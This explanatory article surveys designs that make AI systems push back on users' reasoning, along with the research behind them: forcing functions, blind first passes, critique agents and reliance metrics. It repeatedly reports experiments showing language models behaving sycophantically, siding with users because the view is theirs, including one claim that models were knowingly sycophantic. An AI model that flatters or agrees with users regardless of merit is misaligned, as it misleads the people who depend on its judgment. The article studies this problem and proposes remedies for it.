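# AI systems designed to push back on the user's reasoning by default

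## What it means for a system to push back by default

An AI system pushes back by default when it tests the user's reasoning without being asked. Most chat assistants instead accept the user's framing of a question and answer it quickly, usually in an agreeable tone. Two groups of researchers see this as a problem. Those who study decision aids worry that people accept wrong answers from machines, while those who study language models worry that models agree with people who are wrong. Both groups have responded by putting something between the question and the decision, such as a delay, a request that the user commit to a view first, a competing answer or a dedicated critic. These additions are fairly easy to build, but it is harder to establish whether they improve judgment and how they affect users' patience and learning.

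### One question, four designs

Suppose a manager tells an assistant that her packaging supplier has delivered late three times this quarter and that she is inclined to drop them, then asks whether she should. An ordinary assistant will probably reply that repeated lateness is a good reason to leave, list the steps for a clean exit and offer to draft the notice. The advice might be right, but nothing in the exchange has tested it, because the model had her inclination in its input and its answer gave her no reason to think further.

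A blind first pass is an answer the model produces before it sees the user's own view. Software removes the manager's inclination from her message and sends the remaining facts to a fresh copy of the model. The assistant then works from the copy's reply, or the interface shows it to her directly. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models a tool that submits a prompt to a copy with an empty context, because telling a model to ignore what it had already read did not work. The weak point is the redaction. The models in that study often left gendered pronouns in prompts that should have hidden a person's gender. The manager's message can still bias the copy after her opinion is removed, because she mentioned three late deliveries and left out how many arrived on time.

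A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that makes a person think before they can accept an answer. Medicine has used checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way for years. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in three versions. One hid the AI's suggestion until the person clicked for it, another made the person decide first and then allowed a revision, and the third imposed a 30-second wait. In the decide-first version, the manager would have to record her verdict before she saw the AI's suggestion. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) made the step more demanding. Its writing assistant starts in a coaching mode, and the option to have it write text directly unlocks only when the user's own essay contains a position and at least one argument for it.

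With forced alternatives, the user must produce or consider at least one rival answer before deciding. The manager might see three options side by side (drop the supplier, keep them with a penalty clause for lateness, or split the orders with a second firm), each with the evidence for and against it, and no recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed decision support of roughly this kind, called "evaluative AI", to replace systems that recommend an answer and then justify it. Miller still saw a place for plain recommendations, for instance where an organisation makes decisions at scale. Forced alternatives overlap with cognitive forcing functions, and Buçinca and colleagues count "explicitly rule out an alternative" as one of these. A workable distinction is that forced alternatives give the person more options to consider, whereas making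 them wait or decide first does not.

A critique agent is a model, or a role that a model plays, whose task is to find faults in a person's or another model's reasoning. Here, a second model call would include an instruction to attack the case for dropping the supplier. Possible objections are that the three delays could share a single cause, or that a replacement would take months to approve. A critique agent needs a specific position to criticise, and some systems use a separate component to identify it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a group-chat system in which one agent summarises the majority's opinion and another acknowledges that opinion before offering a gentle, Socratic counterargument.

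### Two failures that need different remedies

The manager's exchange could go wrong in two ways. If she has no firm view and the assistant recommends dropping the supplier on poor grounds, she may show overreliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. If she is mistaken and the assistant endorses her plan because it is hers, the assistant shows sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user whatever the merits. The assistant should still change its answer when the merits change, for example if she adds that the supplier has just lost its safety certificate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy as one case of how models generally revise their responses to new input, and warns that attempts to suppress it can also make a model less responsive to good information.

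The failures reinforce each other. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes students who defer to AI feedback without noticing that it depends on their own earlier answers. The manager makes the same mistake if she treats the assistant's agreement as a second opinion when it mostly repeats her own.

A blind first pass, in which the model answers before seeing the user's view, targets sycophancy. It doesn't stop users from accepting the answer without question, and they may trust it more because it is independent. Cognitive forcing functions target overreliance by having users form a view of their own, which they can compare with the AI's. A careless version could make sycophancy worse, though, because a model that sees the user's written view has more of their opinion to agree with. One of the six interfaces in Chen and Gero (2026), *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level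 Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, runs this risk by asking users to draft a tentative response, which the model then comments on and builds on. A designer could avoid the problem by withholding the draft from the model until it has answered, which combines a forcing function with a blind first pass.

Forced alternatives mainly counter overreliance, although a rival answer can also make the manager doubt a view she already held. A critique agent counters overreliance when it criticizes the model's recommendation, but it can also criticize the manager's own argument, which supplies the disagreement that a sycophantic assistant leaves out.

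### What "by default" adds, and where the pushback sits

Any of these designs could instead be an option that the user turns on when she wants a challenge. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who already improvise such an option by changing the persona setting, defining their own named modes, or writing standing instructions to challenge their bad ideas. Some give up and move to a competing assistant.

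When pushback is optional, the people who ask for it already suspect a problem with their reasoning. A manager with a half-made decision probably doesn't, though she could use the challenge. A system that pushes back by default reaches her, but it also reaches her colleague who only wants to know the notice period in a contract and would find it a nuisance to be asked to state a position first. Designers call this friction, meaning effort, delay or restriction that an interface adds on purpose.

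How a user gets out of the default therefore matters a good deal. In the click-to-see version that Buçinca and colleagues built, one click ends the friction. In the system of Su and colleagues, the user has to write before she can leave the coaching mode, which stays on even then until she selects the other mode. Elenchus, another of the interfaces that Chen and Gero built, answers only with questions and has no exit. A default can also be selective. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) treats friction as a choice that a model learns to make case by case, holding off on the task when doing so should reduce some risk. Under a policy like that, the colleague would get her notice period straight away and the manager would get a question.

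Pushback can come before, during or after the model's answer. A decide-first step and a blind first pass both come before it, but the user doesn't see the blind pass and only has to wait a little longer. Pushback during the answer changes the answer itself or the user's access to it. Elenchus turns the answer into questions, Chen and Gero's Timer Lockout reveals it for 15 seconds at a time, and forced alternatives can replace a recommendation. Critique agents usually come after the answer, when the user has already read a recommendation and may have settled on it.

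### When less overreliance does not mean better decisions

It is tempting to judge all this by whether people follow wrong advice less often. That is only half of the account, because people can also reject advice that is right, which is underreliance. Let *o* be the overreliance rate, the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, and *u* the underreliance rate, the share of right AI answers that people reject. Suppose the person chooses between two options and the AI's advice is right with probability *p*. The person ends up right either by accepting right advice or by rejecting wrong advice, so

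accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides.

If the AI is right on 80 of 100 decisions (*p* = 0.8), a person with *o* = 0.80 and *u* = 0.05 accepts 76 of the right answers and catches 4 of the 20 wrong ones, for 80 correct decisions. With a pushback design that cuts *o* to 0.50 but raises *u* to 0.125, the person accepts 70 right answers and catches 10 wrong ones, which again makes 80 correct decisions. Reported alone, the drop of 30 percentage points in overreliance would look like a large improvement, but the person makes no more correct decisions than before, or than they would by accepting every answer unread.

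In general, a fall in *o* produces a net gain only if the rise in *u* is smaller than (1 − *p*)/*p* times that fall. At *p* = 0.8 the multiplier is one quarter, so a 7.5-point rise in underreliance cancels the gain from a 30-point fall in overreliance. At *p* = 0.95 the multiplier is one nineteenth, so a rise of about 1.6 points cancels the same gain.

| | *o* | *u* | Accuracy at *p* = 0.80 | Accuracy at *p* = 0.95 |
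|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pushback | 0.80 | 0.05 | 80.0% | 91.3% |
| With pushback | 0.50 | 0.125 | 80.0% | 85.6% |

A design that makes people more suspicious of AI advice helps only if they can tell right advice from wrong. If they can't, they accept both at the same rate, and any general increase in suspicion lowers their accuracy as long as the AI beats chance. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right 70% of the time and a person who accepts 70% of its answers. The person is right 58% of the time on average with no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and 100% of the time with perfect ability.

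Sycophancy affects the formula by lowering *p*. A model that tends to agree with mistaken users is less accurate on the questions those users get wrong, and its errors there match theirs, which makes them hard to catch. A blind first pass is meant to raise *p*, while forcing functions are meant to lower *o* without making *u* much worse.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, though wrongly dropping her only supplier may hurt a manager more than other mistakes would. It doesn't measure what people learn. It also applies only to choices between two options. Participants in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues picked from menus of about ten, so someone could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose badly.

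Researchers also count reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the definitions above. Another ten looked only at cases where exactly one of the person's first answer and the AI's advice was correct, which excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. This second method requires a first answer, and 20 of the 22 studies collected one before showing the advice. Asking for an answer first is itself a decide-first forcing function, so if the comparison group does this too, the study is comparing more pushback with less.

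### Reading the evidence

A control group does the same task without the feature being tested, and its make-up determines what a comparison can show. Su and colleagues compared their system with three control groups: people with no AI, people with an ordinary chatbot, and people whose assistant unlocked after a matched delay, regardless of what they had written. The matched-delay group was meant to separate the effect of having to engage from the effect of having to wait. This comparison is weaker than the other two because the researchers recruited the matched-delay group later and did not randomly assign people to it alongside the other groups.

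Researchers measure outcomes on different scales, so they often divide the gap between two groups by the spread of scores and report it in standard deviations (SD). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a 3-point gap is 0.3 SD. With a gap that size, the average member of the better group outscores about 62% of the other group if scores follow a bell curve. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty.

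*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In a preregistered experiment, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data, which makes it harder to search the results afterwards for a favorable comparison.

Several kinds of evidence bear on pushback, and none can replace the others. Theory predicts when friction should help. Tests on models alone can show whether an answer shifts with the user's stated opinion, but they cannot measure *o* or *u* because no person is involved. Laboratory experiments on decisions can measure them, but mostly with people who have no stake or expertise in the task. Raees and Papangelis found novices in 20 of their 22 studies and a simulated AI in seven. Experiments on learning need a test that people take without AI, because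 good work done with an assistant may show only that the assistant is good. Trials in schools and universities test the same thing with students in real courses. Studies of user preference record what people say they like, and observation of deployed products can show whether people leave the pushback switched on.

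## Theories of why pushback should help

The designs rest on different theories of why people accept bad answers. If people decide too quickly, a pause might help. Doctors were trying this long before anyone applied it to AI. If people reason carefully but from one-sided evidence, a pause doesn't help, because they spend the extra time on the same evidence. If they skip checking because it isn't worth the effort, the obvious remedy is to make checking easier.

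### Fast thinking, and medicine's attempts to slow it down

Cognitive forcing functions come from dual-process theory, a family of psychological models that divide thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, effortful kind (System 2). Fast thinking usually works well, but its shortcuts fail in predictable ways. A doctor who has recently seen several cases of pneumonia may misdiagnose the next patient with it because it comes easily to mind (availability bias). Another may stop looking after finding a fracture and miss the dislocation beside it (search satisficing). Slow thinking might have caught either error.

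Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, drew the practical conclusion in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) that doctors could learn to watch their own thinking and apply a corrective rule wherever shortcuts tend to fail. In *Cognitive debiasing 2* (2013), Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede listed more than two dozen ways to counter bias, including forcing functions. A strong one is removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards so that nobody can give it by mistake. A weaker one is requiring doctors to rule out certain dangerous diagnoses before they make any diagnosis. The list also includes a forerunner of the blind first pass, called "exposure control", in which some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient themselves. Croskerry and colleagues knew of no published example of it.

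A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause before a doctor commits to a diagnosis. In the pilot trial described in *Diagnostic time out*, urgent-care physicians finish the history and examination, then spend two minutes with a checklist of possible causes for the patient's complaint. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* suggests using such a pause to imagine that the current diagnosis later proves wrong.

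Checklists have earned an excellent reputation in medicine. Croskerry and colleagues cite one that reduced deaths in surgery and another that reduced infections from catheters. The catheter checklist made sure that staff carried out five procedures already known to work. Using a checklist to make a doctor doubt a diagnosis is harder, because the doctor can tick the box without doubting it.

*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) compared 145 medical students who took a 90-minute seminar on availability bias and search satisficing with 46 who had no such teaching. In an examination more than three weeks later, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for a second diagnosis in cases that had one. In cases with only one diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others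 reported a second. Students in both groups often suspected a second diagnosis but were poor at telling which cases had one. The study did not randomise the students, and its sample was only big enough to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial of SLOW, a checklist that prompted doctors and students to consider whether they were sure, what was lacking, what the opposite view would be and what the worst case was. Users of the checklist solved an average of 2.8 out of ten cases, against 3.1 for the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. They did not take significantly longer, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether people had simply clicked through the prompts. The trial was weak, since only 76 of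 300 recruits gave usable answers and the plan had called for about 168. In separate interviews, though, doctors liked the tool and felt that it made them more thoughtful, so users' sense of having reasoned better is a poor measure of whether they got more answers right.

There seems to be a small benefit across the wider literature. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) pooled 29 studies with 2,732 participants. After excluding three studies in which people had trained with the tool first, it estimated a gain in diagnostic accuracy of 0.20 SD (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

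Differences in participants' knowledge may partly explain why studies' results differ. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports that first- and second-year residents became more accurate when they reflected on their first diagnosis. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, asked 186 less experienced medical students to do much the same thing, by generating rival diagnoses and weighing the evidence for each, and found no gain. A second look helps only someone who would recognise the right answer. Sherbino and colleagues add that novices may already be reasoning slowly, so telling them to slow down would add nothing, and that experts may be the ones who benefit.

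The evidence is mixed on whether haste is the main problem. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, planted distracting findings in case descriptions and timed 58 students as they read. Distractions should shorten the time spent on a case if they make people settle too early, and lengthen it if they add a competing hypothesis. The researchers concluded that the distractions made students settle too early. But *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* reports that the framing of a case changed which diagnoses emergency physicians considered, while time pressure did not. This suggests that more time alone may not correct a misleading frame.

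### Opposition, sincere and assigned

The psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston proposed reducing bias by having people consider the opposite possibility. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), they gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and one suggesting that they don't. People usually judge the study that supports their view to be better research and come away more convinced. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to change this. The researchers succeeded by asking people at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. Forced alternatives and prompts that ask for the best case against the user's view apply the same principle. The effect isn't always large. Croskerry and colleagues cite one experiment in which considering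 the opposite only marginally reduced people's attachment to a first impression.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied how people respond when someone else argues against them. In experiments published in 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared people who faced a sincere dissenter with those who faced someone playing devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better ideas, while role-played dissent tended to make them think up further support for what they already believed. A plausible reason is that sincere dissenters face disapproval for disagreeing, which suggests that the objection may have merit, while everyone knows that a devil's advocate would have objected to anything.

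This is a problem for critique agents, because a user who knows that the software is instructed to object can treat its objections as a formality. A blind first pass reduces this problem. If a model recommends keeping the supplier without having seen the manager's opinion, she can't dismiss the disagreement as easily, because the model wasn't told to disagree.

### Difficulty as an aid to learning

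The memory psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in the 1990s for conditions that make practice harder but help people remember more. Examples are spreading study over several days, mixing different kinds of problems, and trying to produce an answer before seeing it. The idea depends on distinguishing performance during practice from learning, which shows up only later. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who had reread a passage recalled more of it after five minutes than students who had practised recalling it, but less after a week.

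Bjork's theory, unlike dual-process theory, gives a reason to put up with pushback even if it doesn't improve today's decision: attempting a decide-first step may leave the person more capable next time. The theory also implies that users are bad judges of whether pushback helps them, because the easy method feels as though it is working. To help, the friction has to call for recall and reasoning. Questions from a Socratic tutor, which withholds the answer and guides the learner towards it, do this, but a countdown timer doesn't. A difficulty is also desirable only if the learner can overcome it, so a student who lacks the background to attempt an answer is likely to be frustrated and learn nothing from the attempt.

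### Checking as a cost

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, dispute the assumption that people overrely on AI because of how their minds work. They argue that a person chooses, perhaps without noticing, between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, either by solving it alone or by verifying the AI's answer. Each strategy has drawbacks, such as the time and mental effort it takes, and benefits, such as pay or the satisfaction of being right. People weigh these to form a "subjective utility" for each strategy and choose the one with the higher utility.

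A simple way to write the choice is that checking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *v* > *k*,

where *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *c* is the chance that a check catches and corrects an error, *v* is the value of a right answer and *k* is the cost of the check. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a check that never fails, checking is worth 10 cents if a right answer earns 50 cents, and a fifth of a cent if it earns one cent. Raising the AI's accuracy to 95% cuts both figures to a quarter. So a rational user checks less as models improve, and the errors that remain get through more easily.

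Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path ran through a wall. As the researchers had predicted, the explanation made no difference to overreliance in small mazes, because these were already easy to solve. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, but the researchers found no reduction in medium mazes, where they had also expected one.

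The other studies varied the effort of checking the AI's answer and the reward for a correct one. When the explanation listed the path in words ("left, up, right"), which takes far more effort to follow, overreliance was higher than with highlighting and about the same as with no explanation. When the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Raising the payment for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also lowered overreliance. In the last study, people gave up pay to get explanations, and gave up more for explanations that were easier to check.

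The evidence for the theory is good, but it comes from a task that suits it, since anyone can see at a glance that a path through a wall is wrong. A colour change won't show the manager where an argument for dropping her supplier goes wrong, and she might need a week to find out whether a replacement firm is reliable. When checking takes that much work, a designer may not be able to make it easy enough for people to do it.

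Vasconcelos and colleagues reinterpret forcing functions, including the ones Buçinca and colleagues tested, as a way of making reliance more burdensome. An enforced wait removes the time a person would have saved by not checking, but it does not make checking any easier. On this account, the users who clicked through SLOW were behaving sensibly, because the prompts added work without making the right diagnosis easier to find.

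### When the evidence agrees with you

All these accounts assume that thinking carefully would leave a person better off. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes a case in which that assumption fails. A perfectly rational reasoner forms a hypothesis from some initial data and mentions it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and supply new examples from the world as it is, and over time the reasoner would approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot supplies examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true, and the reasoner, unaware of this, counts each one as independent evidence.

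Suppose only two rules are possible, "any three even numbers" and "three even numbers rising by two", and a tenth of the sequences that fit the first also fit the second. Someone who thinks the rules equally likely mentions the narrow one, and the chatbot gives 8-10-12 as an example that fits it. That sequence is ten times as probable under the narrow rule, so her confidence in that rule correctly rises from 50% to 91%, and a second such example raises it to 99%. If the broad rule is true, the first example from an unbiased source would have ruled out the narrow rule nine times out of ten.

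Now take a crowd of such people, half of whom mention each rule. Those who named the narrow rule are at 91% after one example. Those who named the broad rule see a sequence that rules out the narrow one nine times in ten, and otherwise they also end up at 91%. The crowd's average belief in the narrow rule is exactly 50%, where it began. Batista and Griffiths prove the general result, which is that averaged over the hypotheses people mention and the examples they get back,

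E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀),

where *d*₁ is the new example. The group learns nothing, while its individual members grow surer of whatever they said first.

Batista and Griffiths tested whether real people behave this way by having 557 of them try to discover a rule from the sequence 2-4-6. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and stated their confidence, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another sequence.

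| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm. A fifth version, told to praise people's thinking, had an 11.8% success rate. The gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot is large and clear, but the gap between contradiction and confirmation could be chance (*p* = 0.143), so the experiment is weaker evidence for contradicting people than for giving them independent information. More people dropped out before the final confidence rating with random sequences (16.1%) than with confirming ones (1.8%). The task took about five minutes, and nothing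 was at stake.

The order of the top two rows still makes sense. If someone guesses "increases by two", the contradicting chatbot might offer 2-8-14, which refutes the guess but suggests another wrong one, that the numbers rise in equal steps. Random sequences don't depend on the guess, so they keep exposing its errors. This is the best theoretical argument for a blind first pass. It also counts against using a forcing function on its own, because a user who thinks harder about examples chosen to fit her view will only become more certain.

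### Hullman's objection

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, wrote on a statistics blog that results with forcing functions tend to disappoint her, even when the problem matters and the research is rigorous. If interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, they weren't really deliberating before, and the experiment has mostly measured inattention. She thinks the harder problems are those where people do deliberate, but their beliefs steer them as if on autopilot. The manager is probably one of these people, since she has already thought about her supplier and would reach the same conclusion after a pause.

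Hullman still sees some value in the work, since a plain interruption may do more good than most of the alternatives. A follow-up comment under the post, evidently hers, proposes using the effect of a bare interruption to estimate how much of the problem is due to attention, and as a baseline for judging more elaborate designs. If an interruption cuts overreliance by 8 percentage points and a request for counterarguments cuts it by 10, the counterarguments have contributed 2 points. Su and colleagues attempted this kind of comparison with their matched-delay group.

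### Predictions that experiments can test

- If haste is the main cause of overreliance, an empty wait should reduce it. If the direction of thought matters more, the wait should do little, and a request for reasons against the favoured answer should do clearly better.
- People should check more when errors cost them more or are easier to see, without any forced step. Where checking stays hard, they should do the least that gets them past the step.
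- Hiding the user's opinion from the model should help users who start out wrong, even if they think no harder than before. Making them think harder about answers from a model that knows their opinion should mainly make them surer.
- An objection should carry less weight when people know that the model had instructions to object.
- Having to produce an answer first should slow people down or lower their scores during practice and raise their scores on a later test without AI, except among learners who know too little to make an attempt.
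- Pushback should do more for the decisions of people who know enough to recognise a right answer than for those of people who don't.

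## Tests on models alone: answering before seeing the user's view

Researchers don't need human participants to test a blind first pass, in which the model answers before seeing the user's view. They can ask a model the same question with and without a user's opinion and measure how much its answer changes.

### How a blind first pass works

The full procedure has four steps.

1. Software, or the model itself, rewrites the user's message without her opinion and without anything that shows which side she is on.
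2. A fresh copy of the model, with nothing else in its context, answers the rewritten message.
3. The copy's answer goes back to the model in the conversation, which has read the original message.
4. That model writes the reply, and a comparison with the blind answer shows whether the user's view made a difference.

Suppose the copy recommends keeping the manager's supplier and the model in the conversation recommends dropping it. Either her opinion swayed the model for no good reason, or it contained useful information. Nobody would notice the difference without the comparison, but the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

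### Sixty disputes, told from both sides

Christian and Mazor tested the idea on 60 disputes between two parties over matters such as an overhanging tree, a loan or the washing-up. Every prompt contained both parties' accounts in full, one labelled as the user's side and the other as "their side". The model had to say in one word whether it sided with the user or the other person. The researchers used every combination of label and account order, which made four versions of each dispute and 240 prompts in total. Nothing else changed, so a model that judged on the merits would back the same party whether or not that party was the user.

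They measured the bias in logits. A logit is the score that a language model computes for each word it could produce next, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between the two words. A difference of 0 means even odds, 2.2 means a 90% chance of the first word and 4.6 means 99%. For parties A and B,

bias = (*A* − *B* when A is the user) − (*A* − *B* when B is the user),

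where *A* and *B* are the logits for siding with each party. A fair model scores zero.

The average shift was 16.10 logits for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. The smaller shift is enough to move a model from a 1% chance of siding with A to a 99% chance. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. These averages don't measure how often verdicts flipped, because a model that prefers A by 15 logits will still name A after a shift of 9 towards B.

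Instructions to be fair did not make the models impartial. Qwen's bias toward the user stayed above 11 logits under each of three instructions. GPT-4.1 kept a bias of 2.5 to 6.6 when the prompt told it to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. When the prompt told it not to be sycophantic, its bias went to −5.94, which means it favored the other party over the user.

The models seem unable to reconstruct what they would have said if they had known less. Christian and Mazor found the same thing in a companion experiment on race and gender, which used yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and promotions. They compared the models' answers with blind answers, which the models gave when race and gender were hidden. With no special instruction, the two differed by an average of 1.34 logits for Qwen and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. Asking the models what they would have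 decided without knowing the person's race or gender raised the gaps to 5.46 and 9.24. The researchers also put a redacted description into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that. This removed the measurable bias between groups, but individual answers were still further from the blind ones than with no instruction.

For the blind version of the disputes, the researchers replaced the two labels with random letters ("Person D's side"). A copy that sees only letters cannot favour the user, so the researchers measured how often the original model accepted the copy's verdict. Qwen did so in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. This left some bias, but far less than any instruction had. Both models accepted the verdict more often when it favoured the user (94% against 89% for Qwen, 83% against 76% for GPT-4.1). Both Qwen figures exceed its overall 85%, so the three can't all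 describe the same set of cases.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", but a gap of five to seven points is weak evidence for that. Any model biased towards the user will more readily accept a verdict that favours the user, whether or not it represents that verdict as fair. The practical benefit is that anyone can read the blind verdict and see when the model departed from it.

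In these tests, the researchers redacted the prompts themselves. When the models had to decide whether to consult a blind copy, Qwen almost never did. GPT-4.1 did so about 20% to 70% of the time, most often when nobody had asked it to set its bias aside, and the models' calls often left out information the copy needed. For now, a designer would do better to run the blind pass automatically than to offer it to the model as a tool. The blind pass adds a model call and lengthens the wait.

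### Turning statements into questions

A simpler method keeps the user's topic and removes only the assertion. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, began with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The researchers wrote ten non-question versions of each, using a factorial design, which varies several features in combination to separate their effects. The versions differed in certainty (a plain statement, a belief or a conviction), in who held the view ("I" or "the user") and in whether they affirmed or denied the claim. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 prompts ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also scored every answer from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and three similar faults.

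Answers to questions scored close to zero on the sycophancy scale, and answers to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Scores were low overall, with a median of 1, so the difference is mostly between no sycophancy and a mild amount.

Dubois and colleagues estimated the effect of certainty with a statistical model whose coefficients are again logarithms of odds: −0.14 for plain statements, 0.72 for beliefs and 0.82 for convictions. Going from a statement to a belief therefore multiplies the odds of a higher sycophancy score by about 2.4, while going from a belief to a conviction multiplies them by only 1.1. The larger step also introduces a person who holds the view, so it changes more than certainty. Writing "I" instead of "the user" raised the odds by about a quarter.

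They then tried rewriting the user's message as a question. In the one-step version, the same model rewrites the message and answers the question. In the two-step version, a separate model does the rewriting, and the answering model sees only the question.

| Treatment of a user's statement | Coefficient | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1 |
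| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| One-step rewriting | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Two-step rewriting | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Two-step rewriting is a light form of blind first pass. It outperformed one-step rewriting, which fits the finding from the disputes that a model does better if it has never read the opinion than if it has to set the opinion aside. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary for general readers, the researchers advise developers to add a rewriting instruction to the system prompt, and users to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it. The advice is easy to follow, but none of the 40 questions had a correct answer, so the study can't show that rewriting makes answers more accurate.

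Newer models still tend to agree more when the user states a view first. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models released up to autumn 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat. Each model answered yes or no about both options, which cancels out its own preference. Adding a statement such as "I've settled on Luna" before the question raised agreement by 24 points on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

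However, models agreed more when the user's question sounded tentative than when it sounded confident. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?", and 103 models showed a gap in that direction. Many recent models agreed less with "right?" than with a neutral question. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less, but 48 points more when the user had "settled on" the option. Parikh interprets this as a reaction to how the sentence is constructed, since a model that consistently discounted leading questions would have resisted both versions. If so, a test that uses only one phrasing could make sycophancy seem cured when it has only shifted to other phrasings.

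Parikh also found that models' answers depend on how the question is worded, which is a reason to choose the rewriter's question carefully. Models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time, but only 31% when the prompt named both options. They said yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. A rewriter that turns the manager's message into "Should I drop my supplier?" may therefore bias the answer. An open question, such as which supplier the firm should use, would at least avoid a bias toward yes or no.

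Confident claims seem to persuade models on factual questions. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open-weight models on about 42,000 questions, with a correct user opinion, an incorrect one or none. Users who said they were not very sure had the least influence in either direction. The strongest framing presented a wrong answer as shared ("We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?") and cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28%. Correct opinions raised accuracy above the no-opinion level in every model, so a system that always hides the user's opinion would lose that benefit.

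### The cost of standing firm

Instead of hiding the user's opinion from a model, developers can train the model to resist it, but the model may then resist corrections too. *Have the Vision-Language Models Lost Confidence?* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about pictures. One of them, LLaVA-1.5, gave up a correct answer 94.6% of the time when the user urged a wrong one. The researchers then trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, which rewarded accepting good corrections as well as refusing bad ones. After training, it gave up a correct answer only 5.4% of the time, but when its own answer was wrong, it accepted the user's correct one only 1.7% of the time, down from 98.6%.

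The untrained model's 98.6% came mostly from copying the user's answer, so losing it matters less. When the user only hinted that something was wrong, without giving the answer, that model fixed just 3.0% of its mistakes. A second model, InternVL-1.5, did better after the same training. It gave way 13.2% of the time, down from 90.6%, and fixed slightly more of its mistakes after a bare hint (35.2%, up from 33.0%). But after training it also rejected about 70% of the correct answers users gave it.

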